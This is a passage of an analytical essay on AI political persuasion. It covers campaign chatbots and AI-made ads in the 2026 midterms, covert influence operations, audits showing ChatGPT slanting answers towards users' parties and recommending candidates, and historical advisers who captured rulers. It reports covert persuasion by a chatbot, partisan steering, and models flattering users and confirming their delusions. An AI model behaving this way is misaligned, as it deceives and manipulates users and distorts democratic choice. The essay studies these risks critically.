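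The AI's skill in conversation does little to improve the reply rate. According to KERA News, a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when someone answers. Convos, another firm in this business, advises its clients to open with a single sentence, an introduction and a question. Even a model that can beat a champion debater over 14 minutes can't use that skill in the first message. Campaigns could in time train models to write better openings, since replies are easy to count, but rivals would be sending better openings to the same voters too.

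Those voters already get a lot of political messages. Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024) cites an estimate that Americans received 15 billion political texts in the midterm year of 2022, about 50 for every phone. Vector's 3 million would be 0.02% of that total.

AI phone calls have gone worse. In 2024 Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio, tried an AI system that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* reports that, by Diemer's account, nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice introduce itself as an AI volunteer. Voters may have disliked the call, the AI or both. The same article reports that three companies had campaign clients who would buy their AI tools only if the public never found out.

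A campaign that hides its use of AI may get more replies, but it takes a risk if voters find out. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research measures how attitudes change in people who have to read the messages and ignores whether people think this kind of outreach is legitimate. A campaign could persuade the 1% who talk to its chatbot and annoy many of the other 99%, and the usual experiments would measure only the persuasion.

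Few campaigns had tried AI canvassing. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work with more than 100 in 2026, but by July it had about half that many. The midterms were therefore a small trial, and poor results in 2026 don't tell us much about an election in which every campaign uses AI canvassing.

### Whether the results show that AI persuasion failed

Campaigns spent far more on advertisements made with AI than on chatbots. *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the midterms*, an article by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified close to 300 such ads by the last weekend before the vote. More than $187 million had been spent on promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of the ads. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, won after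 one ad showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, won after another showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon.

Tadepalli treats the election as a test of AI persuasion. Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-made ads. If the ads had changed minds, he argues, Republicans should have done better than their polls, because the polls would have partly missed late gains in support. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He takes this as evidence that AI persuasion doesn't work outside studies.

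The gap between the last poll and the result is much weaker evidence of the ads' effect than it looks, because polls can be wrong for many other reasons, such as who answers them and how pollsters guess who will vote. If the polls undershot Democrats by four points, late ads could have won one point for Republicans while the other errors undershot Democrats by five. The ads could also have had no effect while the other errors came to four, or backfired by one point while the other errors came to three. Nobody knows which of these happened. Adding more races doesn't help much, because polling errors tend to run in the same direction across races in one year.

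A late swing would also leave out most of the effect of advertising. If the ads had been running since the summer, the polls would already have included any voters the ads persuaded.

A bigger difficulty is that an ad made with AI still says the same thing to everyone and can't answer an objection. The 2016 campaign ads that Coppock and colleagues tested had no clearly detectable effect, so small effects from the 2026 ads would not be surprising, whether or not AI made them. AI mostly made it cheaper to produce images of things that never happened, and researchers and strategists told reporters that many of these images were too absurd to believe. This evidence doesn't show how well AI can win an argument in conversation, which is the ability the experiments measured.

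Vector's 35,000 conversations were too few to affect the results. If they had worked as well as the Canadian and Polish election bots, raising support for a candidate by about 5 percentage points, they would have produced 1,750 extra supporters, spread over every race in which the firm worked. No poll could detect so few people, so the lack of a visible effect is not evidence that the chatbots failed.

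The midterms are evidence against any claim that AI-made ads are a decisive new way to win elections. If $187 million worth of these ads had swung the vote by ten points in the final weeks, the pollsters' other errors would have had to be enormous to hide it. Tadepalli also notes that the campaigns admitted the ads were not very effective. The midterms provide almost no evidence on whether a chatbot could win votes if millions of people talked to it.

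### Covert influence operations

Foreign governments can ignore many of the scruples that restrain campaigns, so their covert operations might show what AI persuasion can do without restraint. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's first report on such operations, published in 2024, covered five of them. OpenAI rated none above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

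Models have improved greatly since then, but finding an audience seems as hard as before. Graphika, a social network analysis firm, studied three groups of accounts linked to China that were active on X before the midterms, and found that most of the attention they received came from within their own circles. CNA also reports that US intelligence agencies judged the efforts by Russia, Iran and others to be minimal overall. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the first difficulty is reaching people, and that most small operations probably fail to do so.

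Investigators can only count the operations they catch, and a fake account with no real followers may be easier to recognise than one that has joined a real community. In the same article, political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned that some attempts may have gone unnoticed and that targets have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that misuse of its products achieves little, although Graphika, which is outside the company, reached a similar conclusion.

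These operations mostly posted messages in public, so they are better evidence about AI as a writer of propaganda than as a conversational persuader. Some may not have been meant to persuade by argument. Tadepalli mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts posting against export controls on AI chips and in favour of letting Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that any of them changed anyone's mind, though he has no measurement either way. But many accounts together can make an opinion look common even if each post is unconvincing.

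Audience size is also the wrong measure for attempts to persuade a few key people. An operator who used one convincing account to befriend a minister's adviser over several months would have almost no followers, and the operation would look like a failure if judged by likes and shares. So the poor reach of known operations is good evidence that foreign governments haven't yet persuaded large audiences with AI, but it provides little evidence about whether they have reached particular people.

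### Influence nobody intended

People who ask a chatbot about politics have already given it their attention. Estimates of how many do so depend heavily on the survey question. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election-related information. They range from 8% (Pew Research Center) to 40% (National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center), or from about 20 million to more than 100 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults. Even the lower number is hundreds of times larger than Vector's 35,000 conversations. Also, 65% of Americans say they encounter AI-written summaries in search results at least sometimes, often without having chosen to consult an AI.

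Such answers can influence people even if nobody designed them to. To see what users get, the Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine) in the last four days before the midterms. Each person installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT the same political questions through their own account, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no information about whether memory was on.

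With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

A tenth of a point is very little, and the audit measured the answers but not their effect on anyone's opinions. The direction of the slant also limits its influence on an election, because if a chatbot pushes Democrats one way and Republicans the other, the two effects largely cancel in the vote count. Kalla's covert chatbot, by contrast, argued against whatever the user believed. A chatbot that agrees with people may still make them more certain and less willing to listen to the other side, a harm that vote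 totals would not show.

CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes a repeat of the audit with 167 users between 11 and 14 November, about a week after the election. The extension now asked questions in the past tense, such as which candidate would have been the right choice for someone whose main concern was childcare costs. In 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), ChatGPT picked one candidate as the better fit, and most of those candidates were Democrats. Memory made no substantial difference to these recommendations.

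The sources cited also changed. Before the election, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Afterwards none did. OpenAI seems to have added a safeguard for the election and removed it once the polls closed, though the change in the question from "should I vote" to "should I have voted" could also explain some of the difference. Both audits are preliminary, and the researchers say their numbers may change.

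This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI wanting to help the Democrats. A model trained on a huge amount of text has tendencies that its makers didn't choose, and these seem to have become more visible when the company stopped directing users elsewhere. If the same answers had appeared in October, about one in 18 people who asked such a question would have been told which candidate suited them, and most of those would have been pointed to the same party. The people who asked would also have been looking for advice, so they resemble the people in Kalla's open conversation more than those who talked to the covert chatbot.

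The change also affected all users at once. A company that runs a popular chatbot can alter millions of answers with one decision about what the model cites, while a campaign has to win voters one reply at a time. In this case the decision before the election made the answers more neutral, but nothing technical prevents a company from making them less neutral.

### Whether attention is the bottleneck

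Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and that changing a view they have already formed is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether the purpose is good or bad. Reaching people also still costs money, and he cites an estimate that AI persuasion is cheaper than ordinary campaigning but far from free. Tadepalli similarly argues that volunteers in a study have already agreed to read long messages full of information and may not hold their opinions strongly, while a canvasser has to start talking before the person closes the door.

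The usual reply is that people bring their questions to chatbots unprompted. A company that owns a popular assistant therefore doesn't have to seek out an audience, which is where campaigns and foreign governments fail.

Kalla's experiment tests this reply fairly directly, because his participants came to the chatbot for their own reasons and it made its covert argument only after they raised the subject. The small effect suggests that people can pay attention to a chatbot without paying attention to a political question. Someone who spends ten minutes getting help with a tax form spends hardly any of that time on whether taxes should rise. The owner of an assistant does have an audience, but Simon is right that the audience is mostly interested in something else.

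The owners of the most popular assistants, and any government that can pressure them, therefore have much more reach than campaigns do. They would have the largest effect on people who openly ask for political advice. The survey estimates of 8% and 40% are too far apart to show how large that group is, and they don't separate people who asked for an opinion from people who asked where to vote. If asking a chatbot how to vote becomes common, a slanted assistant could have many conversations like the ones in the survey experiments, and Kalla's result would no longer be very reassuring.

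Attention is easier to get on the key-person route if the target already uses an AI adviser. A stranger would struggle to get a minister to answer a text, just as campaigns do with voters, but a minister who uses an AI adviser for his work will ask it about the border crisis every morning. Ordinary users may go weeks without mentioning economic policy. To whatever extent this explains the small effect in Kalla's experiment, the minister lacks the protection they had. He would still be protected if covert argument turned out to be weak even when the subject comes up all the time, so it is important to learn how often Kalla's participants mentioned the policy.

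## Add up the effect on a whole population

To estimate what AI persuasion does to an electorate, multiply the number of people contacted by each of the losses along the way, then subtract whatever the other side achieves:

net supporters gained = people contacted × reach × effect per conversation × retention − opposing persuasion

The effect here has to be the share of people who change sides, not a shift in ratings. The same calculation gives the opposing persuasion, which is the number of supporters that rivals take away.

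The effect on a candidate's lead also depends on where the new supporters come from. Someone who would otherwise have stayed at home adds one vote, while someone who switches from the rival adds two.

### A campaign that texts voters

Vector Political's 3 million texts led to about 35,000 conversations, a reach of 1.2%. The most quoted American figure for chatbots' effect on voters comes from the experiments in *Nature*. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that about one US voter in 25 moved from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. About a third of the effect in that experiment remained a month later.

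| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3,000,000 × 1.17% | 35,000 |
| Supporters gained at once | 35,000 × 1/25 | 1,400 |
| Supporters left after a month | 1,400 × 1/3 | about 470 |

For a race like Harris against Trump, 470 is an upper bound. The one-in-25 rate seems to describe people who did not already back the chatbot's candidate, and many of the voters who answered Vector's texts presumably already did. The experiment also had no neutral control group, so some of those who switched might have done so anyway. If we instead use half the gap between the two opposing bots, the effect is 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and the 35,000 conversations produce 390 to 540 supporters, of whom 130 to 180 remain after a month.

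CBS News reported that campaign chatbots don't try to persuade in every conversation. The votes in the experiment were hypothetical, and the sum leaves out any rivals texting the same people.

The length of the conversations is probably less of a problem. If 5–10% of people reply, 3 million texts would bring 150,000 to 300,000 replies, and the 35,000 conversations would be 12–23% of those. That is close to the share of repliers who the firm says exchange ten or more texts, so Vector may be counting only its longer conversations.

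The total could be higher in other races. Voters know much less about a candidate for county office than about Donald Trump, and in Canada and Poland about one person in ten switched. At that rate, the same conversations would produce 3,500 supporters, or about 1,170 if a third of them remained. The total also leaves out sympathisers whom a chatbot persuades to vote, and the petition experiments suggest that AI may be better at this than at changing minds.

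### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign would still choose chatbots if they won votes more cheaply than advertisements do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary campaigning. The version later published in a journal gives $48 to $75 for chatbots, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026).

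The estimate starts from an experiment on 5,198 Americans in December 2024. Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Both the chatbot and the teacher raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, but the gain shrank to about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three issues, a chatbot was no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

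The researchers therefore gave both methods the same lasting effect of 5 points, but then reduced only the advertisement's effect, because people in a survey have to watch a video while people at home can look away. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect an unskippable YouTube advertisement would keep in real life. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, which cut the advertisement's effect to 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 views. At $50 per 1,000 views, that is $100 per persuaded voter.

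For the chatbot, they paid to recruit people and counted the conversations.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid survey volunteers | $2.39 | $48 |

Each figure in the last column is the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05, so it assumes that conversations work as well on the public as on survey volunteers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overstate the chatbot's effect, since the people they recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage with it than those they recruited through Meta.

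The result of the comparison depends on the choice of 1%. With the median expert's 14%, an advertisement would have an effect of 0.7 points, and persuading one voter would cost about $7, far less than with a chatbot. With 1% and the lowest price Google quotes, $2.70 per 1,000 views, the cost would be about $5. The estimate is therefore poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper, though it is useful for showing how much it costs to get a stranger to talk to one.

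The "persuaded voters" in this estimate are people who came to support a tuition policy, and they may not have changed their vote. In a US presidential race, the lasting effect on votes would be closer to a third of 1.1 to 1.5 points, or about 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the same conversations would cost roughly $450 to $1,000 per vote.

Newer models should bring these costs down. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they now outperform standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A chatbot with twice the lasting effect would halve the cost per vote. Cheaper AI would hardly change the total, because running the model accounted for only about 5 cents of each conversation and the rest went on finding and paying people.

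A campaign also can't buy as many conversations as it likes. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, enough to persuade 5,500 voters if all of them took part. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered $1, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that if 130 million Americans saw it and responded at the same rate, the campaign would gain 57,000 voters. At the prices they paid, that would cost a little over $4 million, which a presidential campaign could easily afford. However, people would probably respond less to a political campaign than to a university.

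### A popular chatbot with a slight slant

A company that already has the audience pays none of these recruitment costs. According to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), about half of American adults say they use AI chatbots. Suppose that 80 million of them vote in a presidential election, that they all use the same chatbot, and that its slant moves 1 in 100 of them to vote for one party. That party would gain 800,000 votes, about 570 times as many as the texting campaign gained before its effect began to fade. The chatbot's effect would also have less chance to fade, because people would keep using it until polling day.

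If all 800,000 switched from the other party, the margin would move by 1.6 million votes, or one percentage point in an electorate of 160 million.

Kalla estimated a shift of roughly 1 point after eight weeks of covert argument, but his result is also compatible with no shift. His chatbot had instructions to argue, so an ordinary assistant with a slight lean would presumably have less effect.

A chatbot might also lean different ways for different users. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's memory moved its answers towards the user's own party, by 0.11 standard deviations for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans, according to CITP Blog. If the two groups were equally large, these shifts would mostly cancel out, leaving a net movement of 0.015 standard deviations.

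Slants also vary by subject. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that most larger models lean slightly left on average, but the same model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. A voter who asked about both could be pushed in opposite directions.

People might also discount a chatbot they think is biased, and *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) supports this. But in an experiment described in UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from a slanted AI. Their views moved towards the AI's position, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. A general warning may reduce persuasion less than a belief that the chatbot supports the other party. The participants were also concentrating on a political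 question, unlike most people using an assistant, so the experiment is better evidence about people who ask a chatbot for help with their ballot than about users in general.

### Why small shifts can decide elections

In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. If 470 people who stayed home had voted for Al Gore, he would still have lost by 67 votes, but if 470 Bush voters had switched to him, he would have won by 403. In most elections, 470 votes would not have changed the result.

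The mass-exposure route therefore has thresholds, as the key-person route does. Even a lot of persuasion achieves little unless it changes who wins an election, because the winner takes the whole office. CNA reports that the Democrats won the 2026 midterms by a landslide, so a small shift towards either party would have changed few results.

Nobody knows an election's margin in advance, so the risk has to be expressed as the probability that a shift in votes changes the winner. Suppose polls show a tie, and the final margin follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 8 points. Moving the margin by 1 point would then change the winner about 5% of the time, and moving it by a tenth of a point would do so about 0.5% of the time. If one candidate were 16 points ahead in the polls, a 1-point shift would change the winner less than 1% of the time. The expected harm therefore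 grows in proportion to the shift while the shift is small, even though the winner of any one election either changes or doesn't.

Another advantage of a slanted chatbot is that it affects every race at once. Suppose ten of the 435 races for the House of Representatives finish within one point. The favoured party would have lost about five of them without help, and a 1-point change in the margin everywhere would win those too. A texting campaign would have to guess in advance which ten races to target.

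### When opposing persuasion cancels out

Suppose one party's chatbots win 3,000 supporters and the other's win 2,500 from the same electorate. Up to 5,500 people have changed their minds, but the net gain is only 500. Campaigns may largely cancel each other out, because both parties can buy much the same models, and chatbots for both leading candidates won support in the Canadian and Polish experiments.

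The two sides' effects won't cancel out exactly. According to experts cited in *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying*, Republicans have been adapting to AI faster than Democrats, which could give one party an advantage for an election or two. Even when the contest is equal and the result doesn't change, voters can end up with more false beliefs if both sides' chatbots make false claims.

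A slant shared by all the users of one chatbot adds up across the population. If voters took advice from 1,000 newspaper columnists with equal audiences, and each columnist pushed readers 1 point to the left or right at random, the pushes would mostly cancel. The typical net effect on the electorate would be 1/√1,000, or about 0.03 points. If all those voters instead consulted one equally persuasive chatbot, its 1-point slant would move the electorate by the full point, because no other source would be pushing them the other way.

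Competition between chatbots would restore some of the cancellation between opposing messages. Myers and Rosenbluth note that Elon Musk's company has explicitly tried to make Grok reflect his views, but users who distrust it can choose another chatbot. If a chatbot leaning one way had 70% of users and a rival leaning equally far the other way had 10%, the net effect would still be 60% of what a monopoly could achieve. Voters who choose a chatbot that shares their politics would also hear less from the other side, even if the effects on the vote cancelled out.

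Candidates can also push back by changing what chatbots know about them. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area who found that chatbots didn't recognise the race. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia so that it would list the contest. Consultants advise candidates to appear on Wikipedia and Reddit, which chatbots draw on. These steps may fill gaps in what chatbots know, and they give both sides some influence over the answers. They would help much less against a company that had decided to favour one side, since the company controls how its model treats what candidates publish.

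### Rare but severe effects

These sums use averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people when a chatbot leaves nearly everyone else's opinions unchanged. Journalists and doctors have described users who became convinced, over weeks of conversation, that they had made a historic discovery or that someone was persecuting them. Others have come to depend on a chatbot for companionship, though no campaign or company set out to persuade either group.

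*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI claimed about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can change the numbers considerably.

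*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's view of reality, value judgements or actions. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with a higher rate in those about personal matters such as relationships. These figures count conversations, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, which count people. They also measure the potential for harm, not whether anyone was harmed.

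Persuasion experiments would miss effects this rare. In a group as large as Kalla's 3,160 participants, a rate of 0.07% is about two people.

Whether chatbots cause these conditions is disputed. The case against is that some people would be ill anyway, and many of them now use chatbots. Schizophrenia alone affects between one in 300 and one in 200 adults, several times OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis and mania combined. Delusions have also long featured new technologies, including radio and television. On this view, the illness shows up in conversations with ChatGPT but isn't caused by them, and becoming unwell may lead a person to talk to it more.

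The case for causation rests mainly on how chatbots respond. A friend who hears that the neighbours are sending coded messages will usually object, but a model that has learned to please its users may agree and add details. Sharma and colleagues found Claude confirming users' stories of persecution and grand ideas about themselves, and users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. A chatbot could therefore plausibly turn a passing suspicion into a fixed belief, but this evidence doesn't show how often that happens or whether the same person would have become ill without the chatbot.

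Health statistics may not show soon whether chatbots cause psychotic disorders. Suppose 25 in every 100,000 people develop one each year, which is close to the usual estimates, and chatbots cause one extra case a year per 100,000 users. Among 800 million users, that would be 8,000 extra cases a year on top of 200,000, a rise of 4%. Changes in diagnosis or drug use could easily hide a rise that small.

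Developers could learn more by comparing their own records over time than from a single estimate like the one from October 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. If signs of delusion among users rose after the update and fell after the withdrawal, that would be fairly good evidence that the model's behaviour contributes to delusions, because the users would hardly have changed in a week.

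Chatbots would be doing substantial harm even if they had caused or worsened the condition of only 1% of the 560,000 people. That would be 5,600 people in one week, and no opinion poll or election result would show it.

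## Learn from rulers and firms captured by one adviser or fraudster

Nobody has documented an AI gaining control over a head of government, but some people are said to have done so. These cases are the nearest thing to direct evidence about the key-person route. In each one, the target relied so heavily on one adviser or informant that other people could no longer correct what the target was told. Useful points of comparison are how the persuader gained access, how long it took to win trust, what the target believed, which checks failed, what ended the influence and how much harm followed.

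### Rasputin and the Romanovs

Grigorii Rasputin was a Siberian peasant with a reputation as a holy man and no post in church or government. He won admirers among bishops and nobles, and two grand duchesses presented him to Tsar Nicholas II and his wife Alexandra in 1905 and 1906, according to 1914-1918-online's *Siberia to St Petersburg*. Their son had haemophilia, a disorder that stops blood from clotting normally. Several witnesses confirmed that the boy recovered after Rasputin's visits. Rasputin may have arrived as each haemorrhage was ending, or he may have calmed the boy enough to lower his blood pressure. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he told Alexandra not to let the doctors bother her son too much, which would have kept away the people best able to judge his cures.

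Alexandra believed that her son owed his health to Rasputin's prayers. Tsar Nicholas saw Rasputin as the voice of the devout Russian peasantry. While politicians pressed Nicholas to share power, Rasputin assured him that he needed to listen only to God, according to a New York Review of Books review of Douglas Smith's biography.

The police watched Rasputin and collected stories of bribes, drinking and sex. Ministers took such reports to the palace, but Nicholas and Alexandra distrusted officials and went on receiving him. Nicholas also kept him to placate the empress, telling his prime minister that ten Rasputins were better than one of her hysterical fits. Rasputin's influence ended only when a prince, a grand duke and a member of parliament murdered him in December 1916, about eleven years after he first met the Tsar.

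Historians disagree about how much Rasputin decided. In the standard account, Nicholas left to command the army in 1915, and Alexandra and Rasputin then chose a series of disastrous ministers, including the prime minister Boris Shtiurmer. Alexandra did send her husband instructions on food supplies and military strategy based on Rasputin's advice. But the historian Dominic Lieven finds no evidence that Rasputin had a significant political role outside church affairs. Few administrators both supported the autocracy and could work with parliament, which is enough to explain the poor appointments. Nicholas also went to war with Germany against Rasputin's warnings, and he replaced Shtiurmer in November 1916 over the objections of Rasputin and Alexandra. The Tsar often did not follow the advice recorded in Alexandra's letters.

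Much of the damage came from the public's belief that Rasputin ruled Russia. False rumours of treason and of an affair with Alexandra discredited the monarchy, which fell a few months after his death. A prime minister known to consult an AI about everything could lose authority in a similar way, even if the AI decided very little.

### Lysenko and Stalin

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, became known in the late 1920s, when Stalin's forced collectivisation of farms was causing hunger and the government wanted quick results from scientists. He promoted vernalization, chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring, and claimed that it would greatly increase harvests. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how expert plant breeders called the technique promising in 1929 but advised thorough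 testing first. The authorities ordered farms to adopt it in 1931 anyway. Lysenko also offered new crop varieties in two or three years, compared with the geneticists' four or five. His plain "proletarian" manner appealed to Soviet leaders too, according to *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* on Seventeen Moments in Soviet History.

By 1935 vernalization had proved very laborious, and it sometimes did harm by reducing germination. Lysenko blamed enemies, which suited Stalin as he began his terror. Other scientists were the main check on Lysenko, and the state removed many of them. It shot 12 of the 52 full members of the national agricultural academy on false charges between 1936 and 1938. In 1939 Lysenko and his ally Isaak Prezent, a Marxist ideologist, denounced Nikolai Vavilov, one of the country's leading geneticists. The police arrested Vavilov the next year, and he starved to death in prison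 in 1943. Rispoli argues in *The Role of Isaak Prezent in the Rise and Fall of Lysenkoism* that the power and charisma of Prezent and others around Lysenko helped him greatly, so Lysenko's own persuasiveness only partly explains his success.

Criticism of Lysenko revived after the war. On 27 October 1947 he wrote to Stalin asking for support against the geneticists and reporting on wheat he was growing from seeds Stalin had given him. Four days later Stalin replied that only Lysenko's school of biology was scientific. Lysenko had promised him 15,000 kilograms of this wheat per hectare, about twenty times the usual yield. Medvedev's *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003) recounts that Stalin returned to the Kremlin on the night of 27 July 1948 after ten days of illness, and that his first visitors were Lysenko and the senior party official Georgy Malenkov, who wanted him to approve Lysenko's report on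 the state of biology. At a conference over the following days, Lysenko announced that the party had approved the report, and open genetic research in the Soviet Union ended. Several thousand people lost their jobs or were demoted.

Stalin already believed, as Lysenko taught, that living things pass on traits they acquire during their lives, so Lysenko's letter was less a triumph of persuasion than it looks. Stalin also needed someone to blame for a post-war famine, and the Cold War had made scientists with Western contacts suspect. Borinskaya and colleagues conclude that Lysenko was bound to win. But his hold on Stalin was not secure. Pollock's *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (2009) describes harsh criticism of him in the party's Central Committee during Stalin's last years. After Stalin died in 1953, Lysenko won over Nikita Khrushchev with new promises of huge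 harvests, and lost that support only when the party removed Khrushchev in 1964.

Lysenko's influence set Soviet biology back decades and helped destroy many careers and some lives. He is harder to blame for the famine of 1932–33, which killed about six million people, because collectivisation and the seizure of grain had already wrecked agriculture.

### Lindemann and Churchill

The physicist Frederick Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell, is a useful case because he advised a democratic leader who had many other experts. The novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow made him famous as a warning. In *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*, Snow (1960) argued that in every advanced society a handful of men make the gravest choices in secret, often without understanding the science behind them. He published the lectures as *Science and Government* in 1961.

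Lindemann met Winston Churchill in 1921 and became a close friend, partly because he could explain complicated science simply. The Spectator's *Salesmen in Power* (1961) recounts that in the 1930s he argued for various gadgets over radar, but the scientist Henry Tizard and his colleagues outnumbered and overruled him. When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Tizard was the government's most senior scientific adviser and Lindemann had no official post. Yet Tizard saw after one conversation that his own authority was over, and he resigned within three weeks, according to a passage from Snow in The Washington Times (2013). Snow called this "court politics", meaning the pursuit of power through someone who already has a lot of it.

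Lindemann made it easy for Churchill to act on his advice. His notes often came with a draft for Churchill to sign and send to the minister concerned, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives catalogue of his papers.

On 30 March 1942 Lindemann (Lord Cherwell) sent Churchill a memo in favour of bombing German cities, with estimates of the damage it would do. Tizard doubted the figures and replied to Lindemann that the policy could not be decisive before the middle of 1943 (*Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*). A survey after the war found that the estimates had been ten times too high, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960). C. P. Snow believed that Lindemann's influence had defeated the scientists who were right.

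The dates are evidence against much of this story. In *Morality of British area bombing*, the historian Tami Biddle writes that Britain first attacked a city as a designated target in December 1940. Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, notes that the War Cabinet had approved area bombing (the bombing of whole cities) in February 1942. The air force burned the old port of Lübeck on the night of 28 March, two days before the memo. The memo may still have mattered, since Churchill had doubted on 13 March that bombing would be decisive, according to the official history published by the Government of Canada. But it could only have strengthened an existing policy. Langworth thinks the real dispute was about how to divide bombers between attacking Germany and hunting submarines, and that Lindemann didn't get everything he wanted.

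Langworth defends Churchill, while Snow admired Tizard and used his papers. Hansard (1942) records a minister telling Parliament in August that the War Cabinet set bombing policy on the advice of the Chiefs of Staff, but Snow argued that formal procedures can hide how leaders really decide. The dates are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's loyalties.

In The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, Snow conceded that Lindemann may have seen the importance of radar from the start. He insisted that the position itself was the danger, and that no country should again tolerate a "scientific overlord", however wise. This argument holds despite the corrections to his history, and it would apply even to an AI adviser whose advice had so far been excellent.

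### A forger, an informant and a president's friend

In late 1924 Artur Alves dos Reis, a Portuguese businessman, forged a contract that appeared to authorise him to order banknotes for the Bank of Portugal. His partners took it to Waterlow & Sons, the London firm that printed the bank's real notes. They told Waterlow the order was secret and delivered the bank's supposed replies themselves. Waterlow printed at least 200,000 notes of 500 escudos, identical to genuine ones. Reis used the money to found a bank and start buying shares in the Bank of Portugal. In December 1925, after a Lisbon newspaper questioned his sudden wealth, inspectors found notes with duplicate serial numbers. British courts eventually ordered Waterlow to pay the Bank of Portugal more than £600,000.

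The informant codenamed Curveball was an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans passed on his claims but didn't let the Americans question him freely, and his story stayed in use despite doubts about his reliability. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented it to the United Nations in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Searchers found no such laboratories, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had lied. The Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein, so Curveball probably strengthened the case for war but didn't cause the war.

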